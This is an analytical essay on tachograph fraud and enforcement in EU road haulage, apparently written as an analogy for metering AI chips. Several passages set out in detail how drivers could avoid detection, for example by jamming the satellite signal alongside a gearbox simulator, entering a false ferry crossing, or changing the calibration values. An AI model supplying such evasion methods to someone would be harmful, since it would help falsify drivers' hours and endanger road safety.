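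The Commission also required workshops to look for manipulation devices at each inspection and to keep records of any devices or broken seals for at least two years. If the vehicle unit had logged a suspicious event, the workshop had to check whether the sensor in the gearbox was the one registered in the vehicle unit. This is a good test for a simulator, because the cheat has put a different sensor in the gearbox and the registered one is inside the simulator. The test fails if the driver restores the original setup before the inspection or if the workshop takes part in the fraud.

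Nobody had to replace a working tachograph. At about 400,000 new vehicles a year, some 2.5 million would have entered service between May 2006 and October 2012. Some may have had the improvements early, because the regulation allowed manufacturers to sell better equipment and upgrade existing software before the deadline. Anderson puts a truck's life at about ten years, so the older design would have remained common into the early 2020s.

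The EU also banned the devices. Anderson quotes a 2009 law against "any device, or devices, intended to destroy, suppress, manipulate or alter any data", which also required member states to check for them. The law covered devices that change the data before encryption, which include gearbox simulators. In 2011 the Commission predicted that its technical changes would make manipulation more complicated, "but not impossible".

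### Recent roadside cases

Police still find manipulated tachographs. The most informative recent report, trans.info's undated *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine*, describes how motorway police and federal transport inspectors stopped a Turkish driver whose truck had first been registered less than two weeks earlier. They noticed irregularities in his driving and rest times, then measured the control unit's power consumption, which indicated that the unit was no longer in the condition its manufacturer intended.

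A specialist workshop dismantled the unit and confirmed the manipulation. Officers searched the cab and found a hidden toggle switch wired directly to the tachograph or control unit. When they flipped the switch on a test drive, the tachograph showed 0 km/h and recorded rest while the truck was moving. The driver and the haulage company denied everything. Police said they had already caught the same company with an identical set-up in July.

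The power reading is valuable because it measured a change in the equipment and did not depend on the tachograph's record. But the officers were already suspicious of the driving and rest times, which gave them a reason to look closely. They then needed a workshop, a search and a test drive to establish how the fraud worked. Someone cheating with less suspicious recorded times might never have been investigated that far.

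*Trans.info* does not identify the generation of tachograph. If the truck was registered in the EU, it should have had a smart one. But the haulage company was Turkish, and if the truck was registered in Turkey, we can't infer the generation from the EU's requirement for new vehicles. Turkey belongs to a wider European agreement on road transport, which has required digital tachographs in new trucks on international routes since June 2010. Even such a new truck could therefore have had a first-generation unit.

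With the switch on, the truck's systems identified it as stationary and shut down the anti-lock brakes, stability control and adaptive cruise control. If the vehicle unit took its second motion signal from one of those systems, the switch may have falsified both signals, and comparing them would not have revealed the false standstill. This is conjecture, because the police account does not mention whether the vehicle unit logged a motion conflict. The shutdown also made the truck more dangerous than one whose driver was only tired.

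*La Guardia Civil sorprende un camión circulando con el tacógrafo manipulado* (2026) reported on 24 November that Spain's Guardia Civil had stopped a truck travelling from Cartagena to Nador in Morocco. The tachograph's records looked normal and showed no speeding, but when officers opened its internal menu, they found that the settings differed from those an authorised workshop had entered at the last official inspection. Someone had reprogrammed the tachograph to record false speeds and distances, and the truck could reach 96.7 km/h against a limit of 90. A technical centre confirmed the manipulation, and the two drivers came under investigation for forging documents.

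A vehicle unit converts pulses into distance using a stored number of pulses per kilometre. This fraud changed that number, so it needed no false motion. Suppose the correct figure for a truck is 8,000 and someone changes it to 8,600. Over a real kilometre the sensor sends 8,000 pulses, and the vehicle unit records only 0.93 km. It also records a speed of 96.7 km/h as 90 km/h. The police did not publish the altered settings, so these numbers are illustrative, but they fit the reported speeds.

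An older copy of the settings, made by someone other than the drivers, exposed the change. Encryption would not have revealed it, because the pulses were genuine. The compulsory motion-conflict event would not have either, because the recorded speed was not zero. The security appendix had listed "mis-calibrated equipment" as a threat years earlier. The report does not say which generation of tachograph was involved, and the method does not help to identify it.

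A Greek case that autumn involved the oldest method, a magnet. Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026), published on 5 November, describes the arrest of a 51-year-old driver in Elefsina, near Athens. He had attached a special magnet to what the report calls the vehicle's motion valve, presumably the motion sensor. The magnet stopped the tachograph from recording his driving and rest and disabled the speed limiter. Police found it during a check, but the report does not explain why they looked for it.

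It does not give the tachograph's generation either. The truck may have been old, because a magnet is unlikely to work on a sensor built to the 2012 requirements without causing a fault entry. But those requirements do allow a sensor that a magnet disturbs, as long as the vehicle unit logs a fault. The driver may have accepted the fault entries and hoped that nobody would read them.

The least detailed reports describe switches and remote controls. In July 2026, iefimerida.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού* (2026) reported the arrest of another Greek driver, who had turned off his tachograph with a button while driving. On 30 September, Son Dakika (2026) reported that traffic officers at an inspection station on the Eskişehir road in Ankara had found a remote-controlled device in a tractor unit's tachograph. The device falsified the driving and break times. The officers removed it, fined the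 owner 370,000 lira and the driver 185,000, and took away the driver's licence for 30 days. *Takograf manipülasyonuna 555 bin TL ceza*, from the news agency DHA, also covered the case. Neither account establishes which generation of tachograph the truck had or what first alerted the officers to the device.

As described, the Turkish device looks much like the key-fob interruptor of the 1990s. It may work quite differently, because a paired digital tachograph would not accept a signal that worked on a paper one. These reports don't give the model of the vehicle unit, so nobody can tell from them whether drivers are defeating the 2012 protections or avoiding them by using older equipment. Police could answer much of that question by publishing the model and year of the vehicle unit in each case, and whether its log contained a sensor fault or a motion conflict before they found the device.

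## Driver cards, workshops and inspectors

A driver can hide his hours without touching the motion sensor, by recording part of the day on somebody else's card or finding a workshop that will alter the record for him. Whether he gets away with it depends on how often inspectors check him, which records they read and how severe the penalty is for a false one.

### Cards and the people who use them

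The vehicle unit can check that a driver card is genuine, but not that the person driving is its holder. The European Commission's 2011 assessment reported an estimate by TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route that about 40 per cent of all tachograph fraud involved driver cards. The same two bodies estimated that magnets and similar devices accounted for 30 per cent.

This figure is as uncertain as the one for magnets, because the police may have meant only detected fraud or only digital equipment. The Commission also counts driving without a card as card fraud, which officers can easily detect, so card offences may make up a larger share of the fraud police find than of all fraud committed.

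Anderson writes in *Monitoring and Metering* that drivers borrow cards from friends who seldom need them, for example because they usually drive exempt trucks under 3.5 tonnes. A driver might set off at 6 a.m., take his 45-minute break and reach the nine-hour limit at 3.45 p.m., then swap his card for a friend's and drive until 8.15 p.m.

| Record | What it shows for the day |
|---|---|
| The driver's own card | Nine hours' driving, and none after 3.45 p.m. |
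| The friend's card | Four and a half hours' driving |
| The vehicle unit | Thirteen and a half hours' driving on two cards |

An officer who stops a driver using a friend's card at 8 p.m. can compare his face with the photograph on the card. By the next morning, the driver's own card shows a legal day. The vehicle unit still has a record of both cards, but the record would look the same if two drivers had shared the truck. As with ghosting, an inspector needs evidence from outside the truck, such as pay records showing that the friend was elsewhere.

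Dutch police found two such cases in a month. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) reported on 27 October that officers had caught a driver using another person's card during a targeted check in The Hague. He could not prove his driving and rest times, and he lacked Code 95, the licence entry that certifies a professional driver's training. The fines could reach €14,000 or more.

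In November, The Hague's traffic police caught an owner-driver at Delfgauw using his partner's driver card, according to Transport Online's *Eigen rijder noemt gebruik bestuurderskaart partner een vergissing, politie vermoedt fraude* (2026). He called it a mistake, but the police suspected fraud. The vehicle unit's history might help settle such a dispute, because a driver who picked up the wrong card by accident would probably use it for the whole shift, while a cheat would tend to change cards as he neared a driving-time limit.

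### Two cards in one name

A driver can also get a second card for himself, either by reporting the first one lost and keeping it or by applying in two countries. In Anderson's example, the Jean Moulin who lives in Toulouse may be the same man as the Jean Moulin who lives in Antwerp. Holding two cards is an offence everywhere, but many drivers do it.

Card offices are supposed to use a messaging system called TACHOnet to catch drivers who apply for a second card. It lets them ask other countries whether an applicant already has a card and whether anyone has reported it lost or stolen. When the Commission reviewed the system in 2011, Portugal and Denmark had not joined. Many other countries often failed to supply the information, and Lithuania, the worst of them, answered fewer than 70 per cent of requests.

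A prompt answer could also be wrong. A driver may "forget" his middle name on one application, so that the search finds no match. The card office cannot distinguish this result from a correct reply about someone who has no other card.

The Commission proposed to make participation compulsory, and Anderson reports that EU countries have had to share data with TACHOnet since 2018. Compulsory sharing brings in the countries that had stayed out, but does not by itself solve the problem of the missing middle name. TACHOnet also cannot detect borrowing, because a borrowed card is valid and its real holder may have no other. The Commission's better idea for preventing borrowing was to merge the driver card with the driving licence. Few people would lend a friend their licence for a week. But the drivers in the 2026 cases were still using separate cards.

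The smart tachograph prevents a driver from alternating between an original card and its replacement in the same truck. Once he has inserted the newer card, that tachograph treats the older one as invalid, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants' *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, which enforcement, union and haulage organisations helped to write for the Commission. He might still use the old card in a different truck. The rule also applies only to cards of the same user, so two cards issued under slightly different names might escape it.

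### Driving without a card

Other drivers leave the card slot empty. In November 2026, Danish police fined the driver of a German-registered truck 108,000 kroner, about €14,500, during a three-day check at the ferry port of Rødbyhavn. Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026) reports that he had made sixteen trips without inserting his card and that the truck had an illegal tachograph. Leaving the card out is a crude way to cheat, because a vehicle unit normally still records the truck's movement, though not the driver's name.

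A driver who destroys his card so that he can legally drive without one for 15 days also destroys the records on it. The firm must download the data from each driver's card at least every 28 days, and each vehicle unit keeps its own record, so his hours since the last download may survive only in the vehicle units of the trucks he drove.

Static electricity ruins about 1 per cent of cards a year, so a single failure proves little. A second failure within a year would be much more suspicious. If failures are random and independent, only about one honest driver in 20,000 would have two in a year. Card offices could search their files for drivers with two failures, but they could not prosecute on that evidence alone, because chance would still produce a few hundred innocent cases among several million drivers.

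*Politie neemt vrachtwagen in beslag op A4* (Transport Online, 2026) describes a self-employed driver whom the 15-day allowance could not have covered. He had been driving for weeks without a driver card or Code 95. Police stopped him near Leidschendam one night, but he kept driving, and they seized the truck when they stopped him there the next night, still without either.

According to the police, he had driven without a card an average of five days a week over the previous eight weeks. Officers can check records only that far back, a limit the EU raised from 28 to 56 days at the end of 2024, so he may have been driving without a card for longer than the police could establish.

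### What a workshop card can do

Tachographs need to be set up and repaired, so a workshop card lets a fitter do things a driver cannot, such as calibrate the vehicle unit, set the clock and pair a new sensor. Setting the clock can destroy evidence. Anderson explains that if the fitter winds it back from 10 July to 8 July, the entries for 9 and 10 July become unreadable.

This attack is closer to rollback than to under-recording, because the tachograph had recorded the hours correctly before the fitter destroyed the record. The driver card should still hold a copy of the two missing days, unless the driver destroys the card too. Anderson warns that the control cards carried by police and vehicle inspectors are also very powerful, so a corrupt officer could be as useful to a haulage firm as a corrupt fitter.

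Some countries strictly control who can get a workshop card. Britain, for example, requires mechanics to pass a criminal records check. But the courts often convict the company, and its owner can then start another one. Britain can ban wrongdoers from serving as directors of licensed firms, but they use nominees to evade the ban. Britain also has no licensing scheme for the workshop companies themselves.

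Expiry dates also limit how long a thief can use a stolen workshop card. First-generation workshop cards are valid for one year and cannot calibrate a smart tachograph, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants. A corrupt workshop, however, could apply for a new card each year.

The authorities chose digital tachograph workshops from those that already serviced paper tachographs, and tried to exclude any with a history of fraud. The Commission reported an estimate that about 30 per cent of the existing workshops had such a history. That figure describes the paper era and cannot be used as a fraud rate for digital workshops. But the authorities could exclude only the workshops they knew or suspected had committed fraud, and in 2011 TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route still questioned whether the workshops they chose were trustworthy.

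One reason for doubt was that haulage firms pay the workshops that are supposed to find tampering in their trucks, and a close commercial relationship can develop after the authorities have approved a workshop. Some firms even calibrated their own trucks in their own workshops. The Commission considered this problem particularly pronounced in Germany and proposed to forbid the practice.

### Seals that mean different things

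Workshops also fit the seals that are supposed to show whether anyone has disturbed the sensor. In 2011 there was no European standard for these seals, so their quality varied widely between countries. An officer might see a dozen kinds of genuine seal on foreign trucks, which would make a forgery harder to spot.

The law did not require a seal on every device, but many officers did not know this, so operators had exempt equipment "sealed" to avoid being fined for a missing seal. These seals had no function, and the Commission noted that the practice added to the confusion and made fraud harder to detect. Officers who see many such seals may stop treating a broken one as evidence of tampering.

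Genuine seals also present a problem of proof. They are issued to workshops rather than individual fitters, so a prosecutor can trace a suspicious seal to a workshop with six employees and still not know which of them fitted it. Inspectors themselves sometimes have to break a seal to look for a hidden device. The Commission has issued a standard form on which they record removing or breaking the seal, so that the next officer knows the driver was not responsible. Tamper evidence depends on such records because a broken seal shows that someone interfered, but not who did it or why.

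In 2011 the Commission responded by asking Europe's standards bodies to develop a proper standard. The smart tachograph later came with a stronger seal, but this does not stop a fitter from breaking the seal and replacing it with one from his own supply.

### The immediate second calibration

Workshop audits rarely catch dishonest calibration. The Netherlands reported a more effective method to the Commission, in which authorities randomly select a calibration that a workshop has just finished and immediately send the nearest inspector to request a second one.

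If an inspector finds a false number of pulses per kilometre a month after a fitter entered it, the fitter may blame worn tyres or say that the driver altered the setting. Neither excuse is plausible if the second calibration takes place within the hour, before the truck has left.

Even a low rate of repeat checks could deter a workshop that cheats regularly. The Commission does not give the Dutch rate, but if inspectors repeated one calibration in a hundred, a workshop that falsified one a week would have about a 40 per cent chance of being caught within a year. Repeat checks would be less effective against a fitter who changes the clock or supplies a new seal outside a scheduled calibration.

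A chip meter would probably need similar maintenance, and someone would have to hold the tools to reset it. The other side's technicians could check on whoever holds those tools by calibrating the meter a second time, unannounced, which might be fairly cheap.

### About one roadside check every three years

EU law requires each country to check at least 3 per cent of the days that drivers work. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) has the latest figures, for 2021 and 2022. Countries checked 4.7 per cent of working days on average, and 111.7 million days in all. The average was up from 4.5 per cent in the previous two years but down from 6.3 per cent in 2015 and 2016.

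Rates varied widely around the average. Romania checked 21.3 per cent of working days, Ireland 0.7 per cent and Malta 0.5 per cent, even after a more than fivefold increase. Cyprus, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia also missed the minimum.

On these figures, a driver who works 220 days a year would have a roadside check roughly once every three years. Countries did 53 per cent of their checking at the roadside, where they examined 3.7 million drivers over the two years, so each roadside check covered about 16 working days on average. Inspectors would check about ten of the driver's working days each year, a little over five of them at the roadside. Drivers on busy international routes, and those whose firms have bad records, are probably checked more often.

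The other 47 per cent of the days came from inspections at company premises. Inspectors can detect a borrowed card more easily there because they can compare the driving records with the payroll. EU law requires at least half of the checking to take place at company premises and at least 30 per cent at the roadside. Only eight countries met both requirements.

### What an officer reads in the time available

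A roadside check reveals less if the officer reads only the driver card. In 2011, downloading a card took one to five minutes, while downloading a vehicle unit typically took 15 to 60. The Commission found that the wait often led officers to read only the card, although the vehicle unit held more complete data and offered a better chance of detecting fraud.

Several of the best clues, such as a logged motion conflict or the use of a second card, were stored only in the vehicle unit. Downloads have become faster as manufacturers have updated the equipment, so the 2011 times don't show how long a check takes now. But an inspector with thousands of chip meters to read would be similarly tempted to download the short summary and skip the full log.

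Officers also have to know what to look for. A study cited in the assessment found that only 20 of 29 enforcement authorities had completed their officers' training by 2009. Initial training ranged from 5 hours in Estonia to 100 in Slovakia, and several authorities did not teach officers how to identify tachograph fraud.

The same study found that 258 officers did most of the checks in Britain, compared with 3,500 in France and 5,937 in Germany. It credited the small British force's success to good training and equipment. That may help explain Britain's high detection rate, although more selective stops could also raise it.

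### Why the offence rate is not the cheating rate

At Delfgauw, where the owner-driver had his partner's card, police found offences in 12 of the 19 trucks they checked. The offences were of various kinds, and Transport Online mentions suspected tachograph fraud in only one truck, so the result does not mean that 63 per cent of Dutch trucks break the tachograph rules. Even if officers had chosen the 19 at random, one case would be compatible with a true fraud rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 26 per cent.

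Checking more trucks would not show how common cheating is if officers choose which trucks to stop. Suppose 50 trucks in a fleet of 1,000, or 5 per cent, carry hidden devices that falsify their tachograph records. A random check of 100 trucks should include about five of them. But experienced officers who pick out suspicious trucks might include 30 of them in their 100. Their offence rate would be 30 per cent if they found every device, or 15 per cent if half the devices were too well hidden to find. Nobody could tell from the police figures alone how much selection had raised the rate or how much missed devices had lowered it.

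In a 2011 assessment, the Commission acknowledged that it could not extrapolate from checked vehicles to the whole fleet, because officers might be targeting high-risk firms. But it also described roadside checks as random and complained that they stopped too many honest drivers. Each description may have been true in some countries, which would make a European average even harder to interpret.

The Commission also set a target of doubling the number of offences found per vehicle checked by 2020, while eliminating the most serious tachograph offences. These aims are compatible only if the number of offences found per check measures inspectors' skill at finding them. Officers can now use remote detection of possible manipulation to select which vehicles to check, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024). If this works, the share of stopped trucks with offences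 should rise even if the amount of cheating stays the same.

A recent increase in recorded offences is ambiguous for similar reasons. The Commission found more breaches of the road transport rules in 2021 and 2022 than in the two years before, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has noted increase in breaches of legislation on working time* (2024). Over the same period, inspectors checked 13 per cent fewer vehicles at the roadside and inspected more companies. Drivers may have broken the rules more often, or inspectors may have found more breaches because they spent more time on company records.

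Some of the national returns behind these totals are also incomplete. Lithuania, for example, could not supply its data on paper and smart tachographs because of a technical error. A European Commission decision (2026) covers the standard form for the returns. To make it possible to estimate how common cheating is, countries would have to report random checks separately from targeted ones, as Britain does with its fleet compliance surveys.

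### What a false record costs

In 2011 fines for the most serious offences ranged from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. The Commission found that fines for the same offence differed by up to a factor of ten between countries. Only 15 of the 27 member states explicitly allowed officers to immobilise the vehicle, and seven allowed prison sentences.

A persistent cheat who was checked at the roadside once every three years would pay an average of less than €1,700 a year in €5,000 fines, even if every check exposed him. With a €58 fine, he would pay about €20 a year. These figures are only illustrative because they combine old fines with later inspection rates, but both are small compared with the wages of a second driver. Staff made up 30 to 40 per cent of a haulage firm's operating costs.

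Some countries also had no criminal liability for companies, so a driver who falsified his hours on his employer's instructions could face a criminal penalty while the employer did not. A few countries had penalties for customers who demanded impossible delivery times, but did not enforce them. The EU had already classed tachograph fraud among the most serious infringements, but the Commission doubted that this would be enough, since companies respond to the penalties they face rather than the category of the offence.

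The fine for hiding a record also has to exceed the fine for the offences an accurate record would show. In September 2026, German police in Ulm stopped a 23-year-old Bulgarian driver with 26 driving and rest offences in the previous 57 days, including about 30 hours at the wheel without a break. He had to pay a deposit of €2,500, according to Transport Online's *Vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op 26 overtredingen rij- en rusttijden, 2.500 euro boete* (2026). The driver in Denmark who left his card out for sixteen trips, in a truck with an illegal tachograph, paid almost six times as much. Because the two cases come from different countries, they do not show that either country sets the right fine for hiding a record relative to its fines for driving and rest offences. But if the fine for a missing record had been only €58, the driver in Ulm would have paid less by driving without his card.

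### Records kept across the border

Inspection practices differed between countries, which gave firms a reason to choose where they kept their records. Dutch inspectors preferred to visit a haulage company and go through its delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records. Anderson describes how a driver who worked between France and the Netherlands could therefore keep his papers at a French depot, where Dutch inspectors couldn't reach them.

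When tachographs used paper charts, German police enforced limits on driving hours much more vigorously than Italian police did. So Italian drivers who normally did without a chart put one in to cross the Alps, and German drivers going the other way took theirs out. With digital records, a firm could copy an Italian driver's data to a computer in Rome, where only the Italian authorities were likely to examine it. Germany can now prosecute an Italian driver who cannot show satisfactory records for the week before he crossed the border.

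Until March 2018, officers in Britain could issue roadside fines only for offences still in progress. When they found a past offence in a driver's records, the case went to a local magistrates' court some months later, and foreign drivers often did not turn up. The law then changed to allow roadside fines for past offences, and fines rose nearly tenfold.

Anderson concludes that the real fix was legal rather than technological. The tachographs already held the evidence, and the legal change let officers act on it before the driver left the country. Some of the new fines probably replaced prosecutions, and he gives no figures for how many drivers stopped breaking the rules afterwards, so it is unclear how much the fines deterred offending.

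Since 22 May 2024, an EU country that detects a tachograph offence can prosecute it even if the driver committed it in another member state, according to the European Parliament's *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods*. A driver who removes his card in one country can thus face a penalty in the next. The officer still needs evidence in the truck or on the card, because the power to prosecute does not give access to records kept at a depot abroad.

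## The smart tachograph: satellite position, roadside radio and mandatory patches

An officer who can prosecute offences committed abroad still has to pick out the right truck in traffic and find evidence in it. The first digital tachographs helped little with either task, because officers could not read them without stopping the truck, and their only record of where it had been was the country that the driver keyed in. The smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since 15 June 2019, adds a satellite receiver and a short-range radio. Version 2, required in new trucks since August 2023, also records border crossings, and its final form can check that a satellite signal is genuine.

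### What the new records can expose

Annex IC of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets out the smart tachograph's design. The motion sensor on the gearbox is still the main source of speed and distance, but the vehicle unit must check its data against the speed calculated from satellite signals. This check targets magnets and gearbox simulators. The 2012 rules had already required a second source of motion data, but a satellite receiver also supplies the truck's position.

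A version 1 unit stores the truck's position at the start and end of each driver's working day and each time the truck accumulates another three hours of driving. The coordinates have a resolution of a tenth of a minute of arc, or about 185 metres from north to south, and each entry includes the time and the odometer reading. Inspectors can therefore check for false distances again, as they could with the paper chart.

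The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018) specified a three-hour count that nobody can reset, to avoid confusion with "continuous driving time", which returns to zero after a 45-minute break. If position records had depended on continuous driving time, a driver who took such a break every two hours and fifty minutes would never have triggered one.

The satellite signal also corrects the clock, which a dishonest fitter could otherwise set back to destroy records. A smart tachograph resets its clock to satellite time every 12 hours and normally logs a time conflict if the two times differ by more than a minute. When a workshop changes only the time, the unit stores the old and new values with the workshop's name and card number. It keeps the latest such change and the five largest.

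Other records help against dishonest calibration and forged seals. The unit keeps details of the last 20 calibrations, including the pulses per kilometre and the seals' identifying numbers, so an officer can compare the seal on the gearbox with the one the workshop recorded. It also lists the last 20 pairings with a motion sensor. But if a workshop pairs several sensors in one day, the unit keeps only the first and last, which gives a fitter who knows the rule a small opportunity to hide a pairing.

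### Two hours of driving recorded as rest

Suppose a driver starts work at 8 a.m., just as the truck's accumulated driving time reaches a multiple of three hours. He drives at 80 km/h until 10.30, then makes the motion sensor report a standstill, selects "rest" and drives on for two hours. At 12.30 he restores the true signal and continues at the same speed.

The vehicle unit should detect the mismatch when the motion sensor shows zero and the satellite receiver shows 80 km/h. The European Commission's original appendix on satellite positioning requires the unit to calculate the difference between the two speeds at least every ten seconds. The unit takes the differences from the last five minutes of movement, discards the highest 20 per cent and averages the rest. If this average stays above 10 km/h for five minutes, the unit must record a vehicle motion conflict. With one calculation every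 ten seconds, the average would pass 10 km/h after about 100 seconds, so the unit should record the conflict a little less than seven minutes into the false rest.

The 2012 rules allowed only one minute, but their compulsory alarm covered only a complete standstill. The newer alarm also covers partial under-recording. If a driver hides a third of his speed at 90 km/h, the two sources differ by 30 km/h and the unit must log a conflict. Smaller falsifications still don't trigger the alarm. The reprogrammed truck that Spanish police stopped could reach 96.7 km/h. If its tachograph showed 90 km/h at that speed, the difference was only 6.7 km/h.

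The alarm depends on five minutes "of vehicle movement", but Annex IC counts a truck as moving only when the motion sensor sends more than one pulse a second for at least five seconds. If a manufacturer applied that definition to the alarm, the five minutes would never start when the sensor was completely blocked. The sensible reading is that movement measured by satellite also counts, because the comparison is meant to detect false motion data, but the original text does not say so.

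Accumulated driving time does not trigger a position record during the false rest, because the unit counts only the minutes it classes as driving, and that classification depends on the motion sensor. An accurate record would include a position at 11 a.m., but here the count stops at two and a half hours and does not reach three hours until 1 p.m.

The 1 p.m. entry can still expose him. The truck has covered 400 km since 8 a.m., but the odometer has added only 240. If the two stored positions are 330 km apart in a straight line, the record can't be right, whether or not the alarm worked. But someone has to make the comparison, and it might miss a truck that doubled back and finished near its starting point. A chip meter would need some other lasting trace, because running an AI chip doesn't move it the way driving moves a truck.

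Version 2 gives inspectors more positions to compare. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020), it also records where a truck crosses a border between member states and where it loads or unloads. Drivers of trucks without this function must record the new country themselves at their first stop after the border, and can record the wrong one. The regulation does not tie the border record to driving time, so a truck that enters Belgium while its driver is supposedly resting in France should leave evidence.

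A driver can also suppress the motion-conflict alarm by entering a false ferry or train crossing in the tachograph's menu. The unit does not log a conflict during a crossing, because the truck moves while its wheels are still. This requires no equipment beyond whatever blocks the sensor, but it leaves a dated entry for a ferry crossing, which would be hard to explain if the stored positions were all in central Germany.

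### Jamming and false satellite signals

A jammer blocks satellite signals by transmitting a stronger one. Under the version 1 rules, the unit must not log a motion conflict when it has no satellite position, so jamming prevents that entry. Annex IC also requires an entry for the missing position, but only after more than three hours of accumulated driving time, and the unit adds no driving time while it falsely records rest. A driver who switched on a jammer and a gearbox simulator together could avoid both entries while both devices were running.

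A false signal could achieve the same result without leaving a gap in reception. A transmitter near the antenna would imitate the satellites and make the receiver calculate that the truck was parked, so both speeds would be zero. If the receiver is in a separate box, cryptography protects its link to the vehicle unit, and the receiver must erase its keys if someone breaches the case. But the antenna has to accept signals from outside, so, like the gearbox sensor, it is an exposed input to a well-protected system.

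The table applies the version 1 rules to the driver's two-hour false rest.

| Record | Genuine satellite signal | Jamming | False signal showing a parked truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion conflict | Yes, after about seven minutes | No | No |
| Missing satellite position | No | No, because the driving count has stopped | No |
| Three-hour position during the false rest | No | No | No |
| Later position that disagrees with the odometer | Yes | Yes, once the signal returns | Yes, once the genuine signal returns |

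The bottom row shows a problem for the driver, who has to end the deception somewhere. If he leaves the jammer on after 12.30, the unit records the last available position at 1 p.m., along with that position's original time. After more than three hours of recorded driving without a position, it logs the missing signal. The EU has since amended these rules, so a version 2 unit may detect attacks that this one would miss.

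The smart tachograph relies on Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, for protection against false signals. Galileo now adds cryptographic authentication to its navigation messages, so a suitable receiver can reject forged ones. Authentication does not prevent jamming. It also does not protect a message's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate position, so an attacker who rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay might still shift the calculated position.

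This protection reached trucks late. The 2016 rules required receivers that could support authentication once Galileo offered it, but did not require units sold before then to be retrofitted. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023) then covered a "transitional" smart tachograph and its use of Galileo's authentication service. New vehicles have needed the final version with authentication only since 24 December 2025, according to Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026). A truck with an earlier version 2 unit may therefore still accept a fake signal.

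### Screening moving trucks by radio

The short-range radio lets an officer read data from a tachograph without stopping the truck. The rules require the truck's antenna to be positioned to work with a reader 15 metres ahead and two metres above the road. The tachograph sends data only when the authorities' equipment requests it, and cryptography protects the data it sends.

The reply contains short codes rather than the full record. For example, the code for sensor faults in the last ten days is 0 if there were none, 1 for a fault in the motion sensor, 2 for a fault in the satellite receiver and 7 if the unit has logged both faults and a communication error with an external receiver. Other codes cover motion conflicts and driving without a valid card. The 2020 regulation added a code for driving beyond the maximum permitted time.

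Officers have limited time for inspections. With screening, they can let most trucks go by and do the slow download of the vehicle unit only when it has logged a conflict.

However, the radio transmits only what the tachograph has recorded. A driver who has prevented the alarm sends the same clean message as an honest one, while a driver with a faulty sensor looks suspicious. The sensor-fault code also would not reveal a jammer, because the rules class a missing satellite position as a separate event. If officers stopped trucks only because of the radio message, they would check the most capable cheats least, so some random stops are still necessary.

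Countries did not have to give their officers devices to read the radio signal until August 2024, three years after the detailed rules for version 2 took effect and five years after new trucks began carrying the radio. They still only have to equip officers "to an appropriate extent".

### Expiry dates and type approval

A manufacturer needs type approval to sell a tachograph, and type approval requires a security certificate. The certificate comes from an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing the security of computer products. Evaluators test the vehicle unit, motion sensor and cards against published requirements.

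The equipment also contains digital certificates that expire, so that an attacker cannot use a key from old equipment indefinitely. Certificates last five years on driver cards, two on officers' control cards and one on workshop cards. A vehicle unit works normally for 15 years, and for another three months it can only download data. Anderson puts a truck's life at about ten years, so most trucks will leave the road before their units expire. Expiry also does little to remove a recently approved unit that has a flaw.

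The EU relies on repeated testing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires manufacturers to test their products for vulnerabilities at least every two years, including products already in production. If they find a vulnerability in equipment on the market, they must tell the authorities, who must ensure that it is fixed, "in particular" by the manufacturer. As a last resort, the authorities can withdraw the type approval.

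### How long the old devices lasted

The 2016 rules gave hauliers until about 2031 to fit smart tachographs to all their vehicles in international transport. The 2020 regulation brought this deadline forward by at least six years so that officers could use the new records sooner. Trans.info and EU Reporter give the resulting dates but differ by one day on the August 2025 deadline.

| Date | Vehicles | Tachograph required |
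|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2019 | New vehicles | Smart, version 1 |
| 21 August 2023 | New vehicles over 3.5 tonnes | Smart, version 2 |
| 31 December 2024 | Existing heavy vehicles in international transport with a paper or first-generation digital tachograph | Smart, version 2 |
| 18 or 19 August 2025 | Existing heavy vehicles in international transport with version 1 | Smart, version 2 |
| 24 December 2025 | New vehicles | Final version 2, with Galileo authentication |
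| 1 July 2026 | Vans over 2.5 tonnes carrying goods commercially in international transport | Smart, version 2 |

Paper tachographs could therefore cross borders legally for more than 18 years after digital ones became compulsory in new vehicles. First-generation digital tachographs could do so alongside the smart tachograph for five and a half years. The 2020 regulation lists one paper and three digital specifications for replacement by the end of 2024. Including the two smart versions, an officer in autumn 2024 might have had to recognise six kinds of equipment, each with its own weaknesses. According to the regulation, this variety and "fast evolving sophisticated manipulation techniques" make roadside checks difficult.

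Trucks that stay in their own country are exempt from the replacement deadlines. Annex IC allows first-generation digital tachographs in domestic transport until the end of their service lives, and a version 1 smart unit from 2019 can run until about 2034. A haulier could keep an older truck for domestic work to hide something, or just to save money.

Extending the tachograph requirement to vans may make driver cards slightly harder to borrow, because some van drivers who could once lend their cards now need them for international work.

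### The patches of 2026

Approved devices can still have flaws. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists two models of version 2 smart tachograph whose owners must replace vulnerable software, following notifications by type-approval authorities under Article 20(4) of the 2014 regulation.

| Model | Vulnerable software | Replacement | Mandatory from |
|---|---|---|---|
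| Continental (VDO) DTCO 1381, release 4.1 | 04.01.26 | 04.01.41 (release 4.1b) | 15 July 2026 |
| Stoneridge SE5000-8.1, revisions B to E | 1214 and 1619 | Software for revisions F to I | 1 September 2026 |

The updated units have new type-approval numbers, so approval covers a particular software release as well as the hardware. A vehicle unit also stores its software version and the date of installation, so an inspector can check whether it has the patch.

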